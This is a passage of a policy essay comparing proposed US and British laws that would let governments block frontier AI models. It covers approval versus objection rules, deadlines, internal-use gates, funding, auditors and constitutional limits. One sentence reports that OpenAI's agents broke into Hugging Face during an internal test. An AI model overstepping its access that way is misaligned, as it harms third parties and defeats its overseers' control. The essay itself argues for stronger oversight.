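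All the Western laws cover models based on size, revenue or computing power. Patchwork, the fictional software-repair agent whose safety case should have been sent back to its author, runs on a small model. In California or the EU, its maker could ignore the reviewer and sell it immediately without breaking the rules for frontier models. Exempting it is reasonable if small models are weak, which the company asserted in claim 1.

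### Bills that would let Washington refuse

American proposals became much stronger during 2026. In July a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers independent audits, model cards and incident reports. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

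By 4 December Congress had three serious bills before it, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation scheme and would let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's draft bill gives the government the weakest power to block a model, because officials would have to persuade a judge.

| Proposal | What the decision would rest on | When | Who could stop the model |
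|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Checks by independent verification organisations | Before release | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Tests by government evaluators against government standards | Before internal use or release | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Checks by independent verification organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | As the regulator's evaluation scheme requires | The government |
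| Anthropic's draft | An outside evaluator's assessment | Within 72 hours of the evaluator's finding | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Only the MONITOR Act would require prior permission for every advanced model, but Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest because government evaluators would work inside the companies and because it covers internal use. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The regulator could require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain a stated level of human oversight. An inspector can at least try to measure a rate of growth, whereas ControlAI's "No Unbounded AIs" clause did not define "unbounded".

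All three bills are built around evaluations. An evaluation supplies evidence, but someone still has to argue that the evidence shows the risk is acceptable. If a government team both runs the tests and interprets the results, the developer may never have to write that argument down, and the state takes on the job that Lord Cullen's inquiry gave to the operator. The regulator could avoid this by requiring the developer to submit a safety case and using the government's tests to check it.

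The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan bill of the three, with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Its main weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured in November, models would by then be able to complete tasks 32 times (2⁵) as long as when the bill passed, so standards written for the models of 2026 would need replacing before they took effect.

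### Britain can test a model but not stop it

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models before their release since 2023, but only when companies invite it to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit this testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also note that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that its access has been under threat.

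On 18 November the House of Commons committee that oversees business policy published a report on the problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and made recommendations on each. Four of the gaps correspond to the parts of a safety-case regime:

- Nobody has defined the acceptable harms and risk thresholds.
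- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
- Nobody independently verifies their claims.
- The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.

The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, and it lists training, internal use and the irreversible release of model weights among the areas where controls are too weak. Its best argument for a power to stop a release is that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The institute could conclude that a model was dangerous and tell the company so, but be unable to stop the launch.

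A law would also have to say who receives the safety case. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) described the law as patchy, with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. It also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Making whoever deploys a model responsible for its safety case would make this worse, since a hospital or council can't examine the model's training.

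In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the Prime Minister had picked up many of the committee's principles.

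Six days later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he rejected them for fear that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas, mostly in the United States and China.

The fear that regulation will keep companies away has some basis. In 2024 Meta kept a new model that could interpret images out of the EU because it considered European regulation too unpredictable, although that dispute was mainly about personal data. Yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell in the EU, where the Commission can now order them to withdraw a model. Britain could reduce the risk further by accepting the report that a company already writes for the EU and adding questions only where that report lacks detail. Staying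 away would then save a company little paperwork. A company might still stay away if it feared refusal, but the test is meant to keep out models that cannot pass it. The committee is also seeking evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

### Approval or objection

A government that wants the power to block AI releases has to decide whether a company can release a model when officials don't respond. Under an approval rule, the company must wait for their consent, while an objection rule lets it give notice and go ahead unless they object. American drug law started with an objection rule and switched to an approval rule after a near-disaster.

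Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer could normally start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor but couldn't prove that the drug was dangerous. Each time the deadline approached, she declared the application incomplete and asked for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. By the end of 1961 European doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Later that year Congress changed the law so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it.

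Kelsey was in a position like that of an official reading a safety case for a frontier model. The evidence was inadequate, but nobody had shown harm. An objection rule protected the public only because she was stubborn and found a way to delay the deadline. An approval rule would have protected the public even with an ordinary official.

Approval works less well when officials can't say exactly what they are approving. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that a simple copy of the drug approval system would suit frontier AI poorly. Unlike a pill, a model changes with each update and each tool that a customer connects. Drug trials measure known kinds of harm in individual patients, but nobody can list all the harms a model might cause, and some could spread far beyond its users. Many companies may also help train, adapt and run one model. Carpenter and Ezell still expect approval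 to become more workable with better testing methods and experience with milder kinds of regulation.

The cost of waiting also varies enormously between releases. Imagine a new model whose improvements over the old one are worth £50 million a week to its users. An eight-week review costs them £400 million. If reviewers catch 80% of dangerous models, and a dangerous model would do £20 billion of damage, the review is worth the wait when the chance that this model is dangerous exceeds

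£400 million / (0.8 × £20 billion) = 2.5%.

A model that may have crossed a threshold for hacking could easily exceed that figure, while a minor update that improves the same model's table formatting would be far below it. The regulator would do better to require approval for a model with new dangerous abilities or a big increase in computing power, and to accept notice for the rest. The FDA also combines approval with notice. A company needs approval to sell a drug, but it can begin trials on people 30 days after submitting its plans unless the agency puts them on hold.

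Anthropic's draft goes further than an ordinary right to object, because the department couldn't stop a model without going to court. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions by officials. But a judge with no technical training would have to weigh the evidence quickly, and the model could stay on sale while the lawyers prepared. A delay of a few days would make an order against an open-weight model useless.

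### When the regulator misses its deadline

Companies want a deadline for the regulator's decision so that officials can't block a model by ignoring it. The law then has to say what happens if the regulator misses it. In European merger control, a deal counts as approved if the Commission doesn't decide in time, whereas a company seeking approval for a new drug in America has to keep waiting if the decision is late.

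Suppose a regulator receives 40 safety cases a year but has enough staff to review only 30. One system in 20 is dangerous, and a review catches 80% of those. If unreviewed systems can be released automatically, an average of 0.8 dangerous systems reach the public each year, of which reviewers missed 0.3 and nobody reviewed 0.5. If unreviewed systems have to wait, the average falls to 0.3, but the makers of 9 or 10 safe systems are delayed too.

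If a safety case is approved automatically when the regulator misses its deadline, a developer with a weak case has an incentive to submit 10,000 pages in the regulator's busiest month. Automatic refusal gives the regulator less reason to hurry and lets it reject a system without ever explaining why. For systems that could cause a catastrophe, automatic approval is the worse mistake, because a company can recover from a month's delay.

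Deadlines can also worsen the decisions that officials do make on time. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that, among drugs the FDA approved after Congress introduced review deadlines in 1992, those approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The size of the effect is uncertain because FDA staff disputed the data and few drugs are ever withdrawn, but it is plausible that rushed reviewers miss problems.

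A law could let a company sell to a limited group while an overdue review continues. For a coding agent, this might mean 50 customers instead of 2,000, with the usual safeguards and no release of the weights. The company gets some income and evidence from real use, and a mistake does less damage. The regulator should be able to pause the review period while the company answers a question, as Kelsey could, but it should have to publish how often it does this.

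### Training, internal use or release

Most existing rules apply at release because that is when the public gets access to the model. A release gate would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. A developer can also use an unreleased model to write its software, run its research and train the next model. As such work becomes more valuable, a ban on selling the model would constrain the company less.

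Thalidomide exposed a similar gap. While Kelsey was delaying approval, the manufacturer distributed the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for experimental use on patients, and some American children were born with defects. The 1962 law therefore tightened the rules on trials as well as sales.

Moving the gate earlier means deciding on less evidence:

| Gate | What a reviewer can examine | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
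|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, security, results from the last model | Nobody yet has a dangerous model to steal or misuse | Tests of the new model don't exist |
| Before internal use | Early tests and the barriers around the model | Covers accidents inside the company | Developers use many experimental versions every day |
| Before release | Full tests of the model and its safeguards | The best evidence | The model may already have done harm |

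A rule requiring approval before internal use needs careful wording. Requiring permission for each experimental version would stop work, but a rule limited to routine use by employees would not have covered the July test. The rule could instead cover any model above a stated level of ability that can run programs or reach a network. The developer would then need approval for the barriers, which change less often than the models, and could run many versions behind them.

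ControlAI's proposed licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations would be easier to enforce but would not be enough on its own, because the regulator would have to decide before anyone had tested the model. It would be more useful to have the developer state before training which abilities it expected, which tests it would run partway through, and which results would make it stop. Before release, the reviewer could compare those statements with what happened.

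### Staff and money

A regulator needs people who can recognise a bad safety case. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, and the SAFE AI Act would give it many of the new powers. For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends around $1 billion a year regulating a technology that changes far more slowly. Britain gave an initial £100 million to the team that became its own institute.

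If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with equipment and overheads, $10 million pays for 40. METR's team at Anthropic spent eleven weeks on one question about one company. A full safety case raises dozens of questions, so a review might easily take ten specialists three months. At that rate, 40 people could finish 16 reviews a year if they did nothing else. Six companies that each released three important models a year would need 18 reviews. The centre would also need people to write standards, inspect companies and work inside them.

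Fees could close much of this gap, since a few million dollars is a small part of what a frontier model costs. The FDA has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, and the fees helped it hire staff and decide much faster. They also made the agency dependent on an industry that wants quick approvals. Congress could limit this risk by fixing the fee in advance, charging the same whatever the regulator decides, and keeping companies out of negotiations over how the regulator spends the money.

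### Who writes the tests and who pays the auditor

The companies know most about frontier models, so they are likely to supply a regulator with tests, former employees and much of the advice on any standard. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many others in writing to the Senate's leaders about the danger of such influence (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, and called for mandatory, independent audits.

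Even when the government sets a standard, a company can in practice write it if officials borrow the company's tests because nobody else has good ones. The company may also favour tests on which its products do well and its rivals' do badly. The regulator can reduce this influence by paying several outside groups to write tests, keeping some of the tests secret, and publishing who proposed each requirement.

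Private auditors have a more obvious weakness, which is that an auditor chosen and paid by the company may lose the client by reporting bad news. This problem affects the White House accord and could affect the verification organisations in the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then cut their pollution.

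All three changes would suit AI. Random assignment would make less difference, though, because there are only a handful of capable evaluators, and repeating a test of a frontier model takes more skill than measuring a chimney's emissions. A central fund would be simple to add to the accord. It would also help with the access problem that METR described, because an evaluator that didn't need the company's goodwill could criticise it more freely.

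A demanding safety case requirement may also concentrate power in the companies that can afford to meet it. OpenAI can assign 50 people to a safety case, which is more than the entire staff of a 30-person firm. California limits its main duties to large developers, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act had tiers based on size. If a small firm can train a dangerous model cheaply, size is a poor guide to danger, so exemptions should depend on the model's capabilities as well as the developer's revenue. Rather than exempting small firms, the regulator can help them more safely by publishing worked examples and letting them reuse evidence about a model already approved for another company.

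Access can also become concentrated inside a single company. If a regulator blocks the sale of a model but lets its developer keep using it, only the developer benefits from the strongest model. This is another reason to cover internal use, at least for abilities that would give the developer power over everyone else.

### What American courts might strike down

Any American law that requires a company to get permission before releasing an AI system will be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that software source code could be protected speech, and that the government's licensing rules for publishing encryption code were an unconstitutional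 prior restraint. The court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it isn't binding precedent, but developers of open models would certainly cite it.

The government's best answer is that it would be regulating what a system does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. By that reasoning, a rule against releasing a model that can break into hospital networks is much more likely to survive a legal challenge than a rule against a model that expresses dangerous opinions. It is less clear whether a model's parameters, which nobody can read, count as speech at all. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's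 output was speech.

If a court treated a law that can block an AI release as censorship, the main question would be who bears the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a state board that licensed films to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof there. A safety-case law instead presumes a system unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. Anthropic's draft would fit *Freedman* well because officials would have to persuade a judge, but the MONITOR Act's licence would hold up only if courts accepted that a frontier model is more like a drug or an aircraft than a film. That argument should be strong for an agent that runs programs and spends money, and weaker for a model that only writes text.

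Congress can improve the law's odds of surviving a court challenge by writing it narrowly. The law could list the dangerous abilities, keep political and other content out of the test, set a short deadline and give companies a fast appeal. Precise wording would also help if a company disputed the regulator's reading of the law. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a court would decide for itself what "unbounded" meant and might not choose the regulator's meaning.

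Companies could also object to being made to write a safety case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A safety case contains opinions about risk, so a company might argue that having to publish one is compelled speech. The objection is weaker if the company submits the safety case privately to a regulator as part of an application, as drug companies do with trial results.

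In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, on grounds that include interference with trade between states. California's disclosure rules would be easier to defend against that challenge than a state licence, because they don't stop a company in Texas from selling its model in Ohio. A national power to stop a release would therefore almost certainly have to come from Congress. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so ministers who decline to create such a power in Britain are making a political choice.
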